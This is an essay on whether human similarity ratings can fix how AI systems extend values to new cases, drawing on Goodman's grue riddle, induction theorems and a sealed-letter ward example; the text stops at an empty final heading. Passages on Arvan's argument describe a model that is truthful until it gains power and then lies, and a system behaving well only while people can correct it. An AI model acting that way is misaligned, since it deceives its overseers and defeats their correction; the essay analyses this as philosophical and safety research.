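# Can human similarity judgments settle how AI systems generalize values?

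## The problem of extending values to new cases, and the proposal to use similarity

Value generalization is the extension of values learned from judged cases to cases that nobody has judged. The term is used in research on artificial intelligence (AI), where this is a practical problem. Developers can show a system many examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and users can correct it while it works, but no set of examples covers everything the system will later be able to do, so it eventually has to go beyond them. People do this constantly and mostly without noticing. A hospital porter who learns on the first day that staff must not leaf through patients' charts does not need a second rule about patients' diaries. It is hard to get a machine to extend values as people do, and also hard to specify what that would involve.

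One proposal is for researchers to ask people which cases are alike, and for the system to apply the verdict on each case to the cases that people find similar. This is attractive partly because people can often tell that two cases belong together long before they can state a rule that covers both. Some formal results and experiments support the proposal, but there are two old philosophical arguments against it.

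### The sealed letter

Suppose a robot care assistant on a hospital ward has learned that opening a patient's sealed letter without asking is wrong (case A), and that looking at closed envelopes to sort the post is fine (case B). The ward then buys a scanner that can read a letter through its envelope, and the assistant has to decide whether it may scan a patient's closed letter without asking (case N, for new). At least two rules fit what it has learned.

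| Rule | A: opening the letter | B: sorting the envelopes | N: scanning the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not open letters | wrong | fine | fine |
| Do not learn private contents without permission | wrong | fine | wrong |

Philosophers call this situation underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several hypotheses that disagree about further cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. They cannot have bought six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, and the total does not show which. More evidence of the same kind would not help the care assistant, because both rules would still fit every case after a thousand opened letters and a thousand sorted envelopes.

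Legislators have to choose between the same two rules. Under article 179 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), a person who opens sealed mail without authority in order to learn its content is liable to a fine, and so is a person who spreads or exploits what they learned by opening it. As worded, the article follows the first rule, and a drafter would have to add a clause to cover the scanner. It is harder to tell whether the article is meant to protect the seal or the secret, since in 1937 people ordinarily had to break the seal to learn the secret. The headings also differ on this point, with "Violation de secrets privés" (violation of private secrets) in French and "Breach of the privacy of a sealed document" in the English translation.

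The problem also arises in language models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a small language model on the same chat transcripts, which expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone could have those preferences because they value cheap and accessible things, because they value American things, or just because they like those cheeses. Before training on the transcripts, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Afterwards, the first copy preferred more affordable items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since both copies trained on the same transcripts, the difference came from the earlier documents.

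In that experiment, the researchers determined how values extended to new cases by giving a reason in words. The similarity proposal is an attempt to do the same when nobody has the reason ready to write down.

### Two gaps

The care assistant starts with verdicts, but many real systems start with records of what people do and must infer people's values from them. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) distinguishes two gaps that such a system has to bridge.

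The first gap is between behaviour and values. Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. If the system's background knowledge includes the fact that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake is the more likely explanation.

The second gap remains even for a system that has interpreted Ben's behaviour perfectly. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to show it, for example by running away from one. Let V be a function that assigns a number to each outcome a person cares about, representing how they would judge that outcome if they encountered it. Let S be the part of V that the person communicates. A system's estimate of V can match V everywhere on S and still be wrong anywhere outside S. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem.

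He uses the word "underdetermination" only for the first gap, but the second has the same form, since many functions agree on S and differ outside it. The sealed letter example isolates the second gap. Nobody doubts what the verdicts on A and B were, or that they were right, but the verdict on N is still open.

How much this problem matters depends on what the system can do. A program that picks the next song only has to be right about a narrow range of outcomes, and de Font-Reaulx grants that music services already do this well by comparing one listener with many others. A system that could bring about unprecedented outcomes would have to estimate how much people value them without any data to compare. Extending values to new cases would be easy if they all followed from one simple principle, such as that things are good in proportion to the pleasure they give. But people value fast cars,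 freedom of speech, national holidays and the preservation of the tiger, which have nothing obvious in common. De Font-Reaulx argues that values are nonetheless predictable because of the way some serve others.

### Cases of a new kind

Researchers call it distribution shift when a system has to handle cases that differ in kind from those it learned from. The scanner is a small example, because every way of reading a letter that the assistant previously knew about involved opening the envelope.

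Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such a shift in a simple setting. They rewarded software agents for reaching an object in a maze, for example a red cross. During training, "go to the red thing" and "go to the cross" earned the same reward. Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. They tested 276 different pairings, some with a colour and shapes that had not appeared in training.

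The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and the scores predicted which of two objects the agent would favour in about 90 percent of the pairs not used to calculate them. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, although the reward had not favoured shape over colour. Brown and Young connect this result with a known bias of the type of image-processing network they used. If larger systems resemble these toy agents, the care assistant will have some settled disposition about the scanner whether or not anyone chose it.

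Some deeper shifts change the system's ontology, the set of objects, properties and categories it uses to describe the world. An assistant whose model of the ward contained envelopes, seals and hands, but no category for what a person is entitled to keep private, would be unable to formulate the second rule. Another might model the ward as ink, paper and radiation, with no single item that corresponds to "opening". People judged A and B using their own categories, and a verdict can carry over as intended only if something in the system's ontology corresponds to those categories.

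### Asking, measuring, spreading

The proposal is to ask people which cases are alike, build a measure of similarity from their answers, and use that measure to extend verdicts from settled cases to similar new ones.

For the first step, researchers can ask people to rate every pair of cases. But 50 cases make 1,225 pairs, and doubling the number of cases roughly quadruples the work. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) describes a less laborious scheme that uses questions of the form "is a closer to b than to c?" On the ward, researchers would ask whether reading a closed letter with a scanner is more like opening the letter or more like looking at the envelope to sort it.

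The answers then have to be converted into a form that an algorithm can use, commonly a kernel or an embedding. A kernel is a function that gives each pair of cases a similarity score. For a fixed list of cases, it amounts to a table with one row and one column per case. An embedding places the cases as points in a space, with less similar cases farther apart. To make one, an algorithm moves the points until the distances between them fit the answers people gave. One can turn an embedding into a kernel by making the similarity score fall as distance grows.

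In the third step a learning algorithm predicts the verdict on a new case from the verdicts on old ones, and gives more weight to the old cases that resemble it. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, analyse a standard method of this type, Gaussian process regression. It also takes account of how similar the judged cases are to one another, so that ten near-copies of one case do not count as ten separate pieces of evidence. With two judged cases the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Write −1 for "wrong" and +1 for "fine", let s(X, Y) be the similarity of two cases, and let every case have similarity 1 to itself. For the letter example, the formula in Wynn and colleagues' paper reduces to:

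predicted verdict on N = [s(N, B) − s(N, A)] / [1 − s(A, B)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate scanning as 0.8 similar to opening and 0.4 similar to sorting, and rate opening and sorting as 0.5 similar to each other. The prediction for scanning is (0.4 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.8, which means scanning is wrong. If people swapped the first two ratings, the prediction would be +0.8, and the assistant would scan. The similarity between opening and sorting changes only the size of the prediction. Its sign, which determines whether the assistant scans, depends entirely on whether people rate scanning as more similar to opening or to sorting.

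Wynn and colleagues describe a robot assistant that steals candy and receives a penalty from its owner. The robot should learn from this to leave candy alone and to avoid other actions the owner would consider harmful, without having to try each of them first. It should also learn this without hundreds or thousands of rounds of feedback, which few owners would have the patience to give.

### What would count as success

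That hope is compatible with two quite different standards, and a good deal of the disagreement about similarity comes from running them together.

On the weak standard, the proposal succeeds if it gives better guesses from fewer judgments, even if some of the guesses are still wrong. For the assistant, this means reading fewer private letters before someone corrects it than it would have without the similarity ratings.

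Wynn and colleagues tested this standard experimentally. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and collected people's moral scores for each action and similarity ratings for pairs of actions. A learning agent tried 25 of the actions and received feedback based on the moral scores. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback, relying only on its kernel to generalize from the earlier feedback. The researchers repeated this with kernels from many language models, and agents did better on the unseen actions when their kernel agreed more closely with the human similarity ratings.

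This supports the weak standard, within limits. The unseen actions came from the same list as the seen ones, and that list came from the "Justice" category of a single dataset. English-speaking internet users in the United States supplied the moral scores. Wynn and colleagues call this kind of agreement with humans helpful but not sufficient.

The strong standard requires a fixed and correct answer in cases unlike any that people have judged. The *Value Generalisation Program*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum (a website for technical work on AI safety), is similarly ambitious. It aims for AI systems that stay aligned with human values "across novel situations never encountered by AI or human".

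An answer can be fixed without being correct. It is fixed if the procedure yields only that answer, even when researchers reword the question about similarity or draw attention to a different feature of the case. Given similarity scores for a new case, the algorithm will return a number even if people gave those scores with little thought, so getting an answer is no evidence that it is correct. In case N, the assistant can check by asking the patient. That check is missing when nobody foresaw the case and nobody is at hand to judge it, and those are the cases where the strong standard matters most.

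Two objections associated with the American philosopher Nelson Goodman apply mainly to the strong standard. First, any two cases are alike in countless respects and unlike in countless others, so people who call scanning similar to opening must already have picked out the features that matter, which similarity was supposed to identify. Second, any set of judged cases, however large, fits many patterns that imply different judgments about the next case, so the data alone do not show which pattern to extend.

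## Why judged cases do not show which rule to extend

Goodman's point about patterns applies to any system that learns from examples, whether or not it uses similarity. Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, distinguishes it from David Hume's older problem of what reason anyone has to expect past patterns to continue. Goodman pointed out that past observations always contain indefinitely many patterns, which cannot all continue, so even someone who trusts induction has to choose among them. Even if the care assistant assumes that people's values will stay the same, it has to choose which pattern in the judged cases to extend.

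### Grue and green

Goodman made the point in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if someone observes it before some future time T and it is green, or if nobody observes it before T and it is blue. No object has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and because the examination took place before T, it is also grue. The same emeralds therefore seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first emerald that a miner digs up after T would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second.

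Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before T and green otherwise. Either pair of words can serve as the starting vocabulary, and if we start with "grue" and "bleen", the definitions of "green" and "blue" mention the date.

| Word | For a speaker who starts from green and blue | For a speaker who starts from grue and bleen |
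|---|---|---|
| green | basic | grue if observed before T, otherwise bleen |
| blue | basic | bleen if observed before T, otherwise grue |
| grue | green if observed before T, otherwise blue | basic |
| bleen | blue if observed before T, otherwise green | basic |

Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green". Goodman concluded that "qualitativeness is an entirely relative matter" (quoted in Dorst 2014, *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*).

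Goodman called a predicate "projectible" if observed instances give us reason to extend it to unobserved ones, as with "green". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the paradox shows that learning by induction requires separating projectible predicates from the others. Dorst distinguishes the task of identifying the projectible predicates from the task of explaining why they deserve our trust. Goodman cared mainly about the first. He thought people justify rules and particular inferences by adjusting each to the other. They amend a rule if it yields an inference they cannot accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they will not amend.

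*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* compares this kind of adjustment with machine learning. Our intuitions anchor a concept in a limited range of cases, as training data do, and we then have to extend it to new cases. Philosophers who work this way can still endorse different results, and so could two people thinking about the scanner.

The similarity proposal attempts the first of Dorst's jobs. It would use people's ratings to pick out the patterns to extend, even if nobody could explain why the ratings deserve trust.

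### A moral rule with a date in it

One can easily build a version of grue for values. Let H be whatever rule people follow when they judge what staff may do with patients' belongings. Let H* give the same verdict as H on every case that someone judges before 1 January 2030, and the opposite verdict on every other case. All the verdicts that developers collect before that date fit H and H* equally well. Asking people today about a letter that somebody will open in 2031 does not help, because the case is then judged before 2030.

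The symmetry carries over too. Call an act "wrine" if it is wrong and someone judges it before 2030, or if it is fine and nobody does. Call it "fong" if it is fine and someone judges it before 2030, or if it is wrong and nobody does. To a speaker who starts with these words, H* stays the same, because it makes opening a patient's letter always wrine, while H changes in 2030.

Any feature that all the judged cases lack, such as the presence of a scanner or the absence of witnesses, would work as well as the date. A distribution shift is likely to introduce such features.

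### Counting the rules that fit

If nobody has judged m cases, and each is either wrong or fine, there are 2^m ways to fill in the missing verdicts, all consistent with the verdicts already given. In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, an agent received feedback on 25 actions and had to choose among 25 others. If each of those others had simply been right or wrong, there would have been 2^25, or 33,554,432, ways to judge them that fitted the feedback.

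Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general result in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With k possible verdicts and m unjudged cases, there are k^m ways to fill in the missing verdicts, and exactly k^(m−1) of them give any particular verdict on any particular unjudged case. Their example is a function that maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range. A learner sees that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible outputs for 0.

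Given that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, because they see the rule f(x) = x. But f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, also fits, and it sends 0 to 9. Machine learning textbooks recommend choosing a small class of candidate rules, so that a good fit is unlikely to be luck. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this advice does not choose between the two rules, because the first belongs to a class of 361 straight-line rules and the second belongs to a different class of the same size.

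No-free-lunch theorems go beyond counting the possible completions by averaging over them. Suppose a learner predicts that scanning the letter is wrong. Scanning is wrong in half of the 2^m completions and fine in the other half, so either prediction would be correct in half of them. If every completion has equal weight, any learner is right on half of the unjudged cases, on average. A learner that followed human similarity would therefore do no better than one that did the opposite.

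This result depends on giving every completion equal weight, which makes each unjudged verdict independent of the others, with even odds either way. After a thousand verdicts that opening a patient's letters is wrong, the chance that the next such case is wrong would still be one half, and nobody believes that about human values. The number of completions is the same whatever the weights, but the conclusion that learning cannot beat chance requires assuming that verdicts are unrelated to one another.

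Ebtekar and colleagues prove that trying to learn better weights from experience meets the same obstacle one level up. Their evolutionary example is an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from inputs to answers. On the first three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11, and only the creatures that return the input unchanged survive. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on day four. A developer who argues that human-like generalization worked on earlier wards is in a similar position. That record also has to be extended to the next ward, which requires some preference among rules that comes from outside the data.

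### Entrenchment

Goodman suggested that the preference comes from the history of our language. People have made many successful predictions using "green" and none using "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. Under his rule, when two hypotheses conflict, we choose the one with the better entrenched predicates.

Many philosophers find the appeal to entrenchment unsatisfying, because a history of use seems too accidental to support a logic of induction. Dorst thinks they dismiss it too quickly. If the goal is to describe which inferences people accept, entrenchment doesn't also have to justify them. W. V. Quine appealed instead to an innate sense of similarity, which would explain why certain words became entrenched.

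Entrenchment does rule out "wrine", but it is less useful for the sealed letter, because people have talked about both opening letters and keeping secrets for centuries. In ethics, a predicate's long history is also a doubtful reason to rely on it. For much of European history, people used the well-entrenched predicate "of noble birth" to decide who deserved what.

### Simplicity and universal induction

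H* is more complicated than H only in a language that has "wrong" and "fine" as basic words, where it needs an extra clause about the date. In a language whose basic words are "wrine" and "fong", H needs the extra clause. Ebtekar and colleagues make the more general point that, for any preferences among hypotheses, some code gives the preferred ones the shortest descriptions. Calling a rule simple may therefore add nothing to saying that one prefers it.

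Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an ambitious attempt to make simplicity precise. It treats every possible computer program as a way of predicting the data, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No computer could carry it out in full, but it serves as an ideal. If H* takes 20 more bits to write than H, then H starts with odds of about a million to one in its favour (2^20 = 1,048,576).

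But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and a machine with "wrine" built in could reverse the odds. Evidence from before 2030 would not change those odds, because all of it fits H and H* equally well. Defenders reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translating program of fixed length, so the choice changes the weights by at most a fixed factor. But evidence can eventually outweigh that factor only if it fits one hypothesis better than the other.

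The theory does guarantee a limit on total loss. If a program has weight w, the mixture of all programs gives any sequence of data at least w times the probability that this program gives it. The mixture's total loss over the sequence, measured in bits as the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened, therefore exceeds the program's by at most log₂(1/w). A learner that started out favouring H* would open a letter in 2030, someone would object, and the objection would rule out H*. That is tolerable if the mistake is as minor as opening a letter and somebody notices it.

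Ebtekar and colleagues propose giving the learner access to all the information that already exists, for example a snapshot of the web, and favouring programs that are short given that information. They do this instead of looking for a neutral machine. They call the information available to the learner its information vantage point. From ours, we can easily arrive at f(x) = x after the first example, but nobody could single out the rival formula before seeing all three. They prove that another method can do substantially better than this ideal only if its code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks.

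On this account, human similarity ratings are information that developers could add to the vantage point. The ratings can improve predictions only to the extent that they carry information about the verdicts that was not already available.

### Scorzato's appeal to measurement

In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) tries to break the symmetry between green and grue without a privileged language. He starts from an extreme form of the problem. Any theory, however long, can be written as "Ξ = 0" with a suitable definition of Ξ. If people judge simplicity by the length of the text, all theories are then equally simple.

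He answers that theories also have to list what people can measure directly. He argues that a single direct measurement gives a central value and a convex range of error, meaning that any value between two values in the range is also in the range. A thermometer reading can be 20 degrees, plus or minus one, but it can't be "either about 20 or about 30". If someone examines a green emerald close to time T, with a small uncertainty about both the colour and the time, the range of error is a single box on a chart of green and blue. On a chart of grue and bleen, it splits into two separate boxes, because the observer can't tell whether the observation fell before or after T.

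A supporter of grue could claim to have an instrument that detects it directly. Scorzato replies that such an instrument would either be less accurate or require a new measurable quantity, which would make the theory longer. He therefore defines a theory's complexity as the length of its assumptions in the shortest logically equivalent formulation that preserves what people can measure and how precisely.

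He applies the idea to a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its supporters must assume that people rarely lie, except that those who say they have lived in Bielefeld always do. They could hide the exception by inventing the term "Ξ-people" for everybody else. But to use that term throughout science without losing accuracy, researchers would have to ask in every survey, whatever its subject, whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld.

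This is a good reason to treat green and grue differently, and a similar reason should work against "wrine". An observer can often tell that an act was wrong without knowing when anyone first judged a case of that kind, but would need to know this to tell that it was wrine. However, moral verdicts are not instrument readings, and it is unclear what a convex range of error would be for them. Scorzato's account is also limited to which theories scientists accept, and he does not claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He expects several theories to survive, with different balances of accuracy and simplicity.

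### Ordinary rivals

Even if some form of simplicity rules out H* and everything like it, both rules about letters remain. Neither mentions a date, both use familiar words, and a ward manager could check whether staff were following either one.

Simplicity may favour the wrong rule. In a language of objects and movements, "do not open letters" is much shorter than "do not learn private contents without permission", which needs definitions of privacy, permission and learning. An assistant that preferred simple rules in that language would scan the sealed letter, since scanning does not open it. In English, which already has words for privacy and permission, the difference in length almost disappears. So the choice of language matters even when neither language is contrived.

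In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) describes the same difficulty in evaluating AI systems. A system that does well on a legal test may be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied, or at recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions may fit the system's results on every test item but lead to different predictions about a research request that requires finding current law. Adding more items of the same type may not show which description is right. Reynolds mentions vendors who claimed that the way they had built their legal research tools made them free of hallucinations. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries.

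Reynolds holds that only a particular inference, from certain results to certain new cases, can be projectible, so it makes no sense to call a test projectible in general. He does not think a history of use is enough to establish projectibility. He looks for evidence from samples of the new cases, deliberate changes to features that might matter, background knowledge, and repetition in new settings. He thinks "a bare assertion that source and target are similar" cannot replace any of these.

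Developers can narrow down the rules about letters by deliberately changing the case. Suppose a patient with both hands in plaster asks the assistant to open her letter. If people say this is fine, that rules out "do not open letters". "Do not open letters without permission" remains possible and allows the scan, so the developers need another case, perhaps one in which a letter falls open and the assistant could read it without touching it. Questions like these can separate ordinary rival rules a few at a time. But no question that people answer before 2030 can separate H from H*, so the developers have to rely on some prior preference to choose between them.

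### Whether there is a rule to find

All of this assumes that people follow a definite rule and that the difficulty is finding out which one. The philosopher Saul Kripke questioned that assumption in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, as Dorst explains it, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant another function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, they should have answered 5 to be faithful to their earlier meaning.

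Their earlier sums fit both functions. They might reply that their method was to make a heap of 68 marbles and a heap of 57, push the heaps together and count. But they have also used the word "count" only finitely often, and the sceptic can say that they meant "quount", which agrees with counting except when a heap was made by combining others, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. Each explanation of a rule uses further words that the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way. The sceptic concludes that no fact about the person made it true that they meant plus.

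Dorst argues that this undermines Goodman's appeal to entrenchment. To know that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", we have to know that people in the past meant green by the word, but everything they said also fits grue. He leaves open whether to accept the arguments that lead to this result.

Kripke's sceptical argument is little help in deciding what to do about values, because it applies equally to 68 plus 57, and nobody doubts that the answer is 125. But a more modest possibility is that some rules may be unsettled for particular cases. The people who drafted the Swiss law on sealed mail in 1937 may never have considered whether they were protecting the seal or the secret. A nurse who tells the assistant not to open letters may have no view about scanners until someone asks her. If so, the system has nothing to discover beforehand, and her answer partly creates the rule it appears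 to report. More data about her past verdicts would not help, because someone still has to decide, and a system that returned a confident answer would be deciding for her.

### Arvan's impossibility argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks that problems of this kind make reliable alignment impossible. He made the argument for general readers in a January 2025 Scientific American article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*.

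1. A language model can learn an effectively infinite number of functions, since users can enter any prompt they can think of and the model can end up in any number of situations.
2. To align a model reliably, researchers would need to know how it is likely to behave across all those conditions.
3. Safety tests and studies of a model's internal workings cover only a tiny part of them. No test has examined a model that really had power over humanity.
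4. Whatever the evidence, misaligned functions fit it as well as aligned ones do.

He concludes that researchers cannot find out whether a model has learned a misaligned function until it misbehaves. To illustrate the fourth premise, he compares a function under which the model tells people the truth with one under which it does so only until midnight on 1 January 2026, when it gains power over humanity and starts lying to achieve its goals. That date has passed, which rules out that particular function but not similar ones with later dates.

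The fourth premise is Goodman's riddle, and it is true. The first is true of what a model could learn, but training does not produce all functions equally often. The toy agents that Brown and Young trained had fairly predictable preferences between objects in pairings they had never encountered. The second premise depends on what "reliably" means. If it means excluding every alternative that fits the evidence, nobody can do that for a language model or a bridge. If it means making bad behaviour sufficiently improbable, the probability of the alternatives matters, and their number does not determine it.

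Arvan also argues that misalignment is always far more probable because misaligned functions vastly outnumber aligned ones. This does not follow, because an infinite number of alternatives can have a very small total probability. Suppose that adding a reversal clause to a rule takes 10 bits plus the bits needed to write the date, and that each extra bit halves a rule's weight. If no date's code is the beginning of another's, the weights for all possible dates add up to no more than one. All the dated versions together then have at most 1/1,024 of the weight of the plain rule. Arvan therefore needs an argument about weights as well as a count. The calculation assumes a language in which the reversal needs an extra clause, so it does not refute someone who starts from "wrine".

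A system with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it, whereas an emerald has nothing to gain by turning out blue. "Behave well while people can correct you" is a short rule that mentions no date, so a preference for simplicity may not rule it out. This is a serious worry about AI systems in particular, and it depends on how systems come to have goals and whether they can tell when someone is testing them. Goodman's riddle does not answer either question.

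Without that addition, the argument applies to people as well as to AI systems. A nurse's thirty years of discretion fit both the rule "keep patients' secrets" and the rule "keep patients' secrets until a famous one is admitted". Parents cannot rule out that a child has learned to be honest only until the age of forty. We teach people anyway, usually with tolerable results. Arvan would keep AI systems in line as we do people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But expecting deterrence to keep working also means extending a rule from past cases, and those cases fit grue-like rules under which deterrence later fails.

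He could reply that we know far more about people. People have watched one another grow up, take office and keep or break promises for thousands of years, and a hospital draws on that experience when it hires a nurse. Nobody has a comparable record for language models. This is a good reason to trust a model's test results less than a nurse's performance on probation, but the difference is in the amount of background evidence, and researchers can gather more.

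## Whether similarity presupposes the features it is meant to supply

If judged cases do not show which rule to extend, developers could use people's judgments of which cases are alike to choose one. But in his 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" and argued that philosophers who use it to explain something have usually assumed what they set out to explain. If people have to decide what matters about opening a letter before they can say whether scanning resembles it, developers could use that decision directly and would not need the similarity judgment.

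### Seven complaints and one argument

Goodman's seven strictures concern uses that philosophers had made of similarity. Similarity does not make one thing a picture of another, since two dimes are alike but neither is a picture of the other. It does not explain why two marks are the same letter, because a small "a" can look more like a "d" than like a capital "A". Nor does it explain why two events count as the same action. Someone who has just swatted a fly and is told to "do that again" may reasonably ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the same movements. Soft sounds resemble soft materials in some way, but any two things resemble each other in some way, so similarity does not explain metaphor either. The other three strictures, which matter most for the proposal, concern predicting, defining qualities and counting shared properties.

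Behind them is a single argument, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Any two things have some property in common, so calling two things similar, without saying how, excludes nothing.
2. Counting shared properties does not help, because every pair of things shares the same number.
3. To say that one pair is more alike than another, someone therefore has to select certain properties or give them more weight, and the selection depends on who is comparing and why.
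4. Once someone has named the property, "these are similar in having it" adds nothing to "these both have it".

Goodman concluded that similarity, under analysis, tends either to disappear or to need the very thing it was supposed to explain.

### Counting shared properties

Every pair of things shares the same number of properties, and the proof is short. Goodman treats a property as the class of things that have it. Suppose the world contains only the three acts from the ward: opening the letter (A), sorting the envelopes (B) and scanning the letter (N). They form seven classes with at least one member, and each class happens to have an ordinary description.

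| Class | What its members, and only they, have in common |
|---|---|
| A | breaks the seal |
| B | leaves the contents unread |
| N | uses a scanner |
| A and B | needs no scanner |
| A and N | reveals the contents |
| B and N | leaves the seal intact |
| A, B and N | involves a patient's closed letter |

Opening and scanning share two classes, "reveals the contents" and "involves a patient's closed letter". Sorting and scanning also share two, and so do opening and sorting.

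The same result holds for any number of things, n. A class that contains two particular things can include or exclude each of the other n − 2, so there are 2^(n−2) such classes, whichever two things we start with. In the list of 50 actions that Wynn and colleagues used, any two actions share 2^48 properties, or about 281 trillion. Picking up illegal items at the post office therefore has as much in common with the most innocent action on the list as with the most criminal one.

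Satosi Watanabe, a physicist, proved a similar result and named it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it seems to imply that a swan and an ugly duckling are as similar as two swans. As Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022), Goodman's version needs a property for every class, whereas Watanabe's only needs predicates that people can combine with "and", "or" and "not". For example, the six most specific predicates for how a die lands are "lands one", "lands two" and so on, and every other predicate joins some of these with "or", which makes 2^6 = 64 in all. If one die lands on two and another on five, 16 predicates are true of both, 16 are true only of the first die and 16 only of the second. The dice therefore share one third of the 48 predicates that are true of at least one of them, and the fraction is the same for any two different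 results.

Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) covers both the ugly duckling and Goodman's grue emeralds with one general theorem. If every way of filling in the missing verdicts counts equally, past verdicts support no particular answer about the next case. Similarly, if every property counts equally, shared properties make no pair more similar than any other. Neither result holds once some possibilities or properties are given more weight than others. Someone can therefore deny that a swan is as similar to a duckling as to another swan, but they have to explain where the weights come from.

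In the ward example, suppose the similarity of two acts is the total weight of the properties they share. Scanning and opening both reveal the contents, scanning and sorting both leave the seal intact, and all three acts involve a patient's closed letter. So scanning is more similar to opening if "reveals the contents" has more weight than "leaves the seal intact", and more similar to sorting if it has less.

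In *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, Imafuku (2025) bases the weights on the length of computer programs. To compare two objects, Imafuku takes all the programs that pick out a class containing the first and measures what share of their total weight belongs to programs whose class also contains the second. An adjustable setting, which Imafuku compares to temperature, determines how quickly weight falls as programs get longer. At low temperatures only the shortest programs matter. At one intermediate temperature each extra bit halves the weight, as in Solomonoff induction. At infinite temperature all programs count equally, and the ugly duckling theorem holds again.

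Suppose each class on the ward has one program, and "leaves the seal intact" takes 10 bits while "reveals the contents" takes 13. If each bit halves the weight, the seal counts eight times as much as the contents, and scanning resembles sorting more than opening. On a machine with a built-in command for private contents, the lengths could be reversed, and scanning would then resemble opening more than sorting. Imafuku's measure ranks the pairs, but the choice of programming language determines which pair ranks higher.

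### Who compares, and why

Goodman thought that the importance of each feature changes from one comparison to the next. At an airport check-in, he wrote, a spectator may compare bags by shape, size and colour, while the pilot is more concerned with weight and the passenger with destination and ownership. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid. The colourless liquids look more alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid. The red liquid is water with vegetable dye, so a thirsty person would group it with the plain water.

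People on the ward could disagree in the same way without anyone making a mistake. A clerk who must deliver letters undamaged may think scanning a letter is much like sorting it, because the envelope arrives intact either way. The patient may think scanning is much like opening the letter, because either way a stranger learns what her sister wrote.

Motion is also relative, and physicists still talk about it, but Goodman accepted the comparison with similarity only up to a point. Stating the frame of reference completes a claim about motion, whereas stating the shared property makes the word "similar" redundant. A developer who can write "scanning is similar to opening in that both reveal private contents" can also write a rule about private contents, which the assistant can follow without any measure of similarity.

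*Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner 1993) objects that Goodman's charge of redundancy ignores how people use similarity. People usually weigh several properties together, and how they combine them affects the result even after someone has listed the properties. They also rely on similarity when they do not know which properties matter. Someone who meets an unfamiliar snake that looks like a rattlesnake is wise to keep away, even without knowing which shared feature goes with venom. This objection seems right, and it limits Goodman's charge to cases in which people can name the relevant property, whereas similarity ratings are meant to help when they cannot.

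Still, the advice about the snake is good only because appearance and venom have gone together in snakes that people already know. This is close to Goodman's fifth stricture, on prediction. He argued that the future will be like the past whatever happens, because any new point on a graph lies on some curve through the old ones. We therefore cannot use similarity to choose which curve to follow. He suspected instead that "inductive practice may provide the basis for some canons of similarity". We may count things as similar because we have learned to make successful predictions from one to the other.

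If Goodman was right, people's similarity ratings of letters and scanners contain some of what they have learned about privacy. A system that has not learned those things could benefit from the ratings, but they would be less useful for an act so new that people have no experience with anything like it.

Goodman also discussed something close to the proposal. Psychologists had asked people to compare sensory qualities, such as colours, in pairs, and had used the answers to make maps that place similar qualities close together. If several methods produce nearly the same map, he was willing to accept it as a standard measure of similarity for those qualities. He denied that researchers could check the map against everyday judgments, because everyday conditions vary too much to supply a fixed standard. He thought the experiments "create rather than reflect a measure of sensory similarity". And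 accurate maps of separate qualities would not combine into a constant measure for whole objects, since people keep changing how much each quality counts.

### Deriving features from similarity

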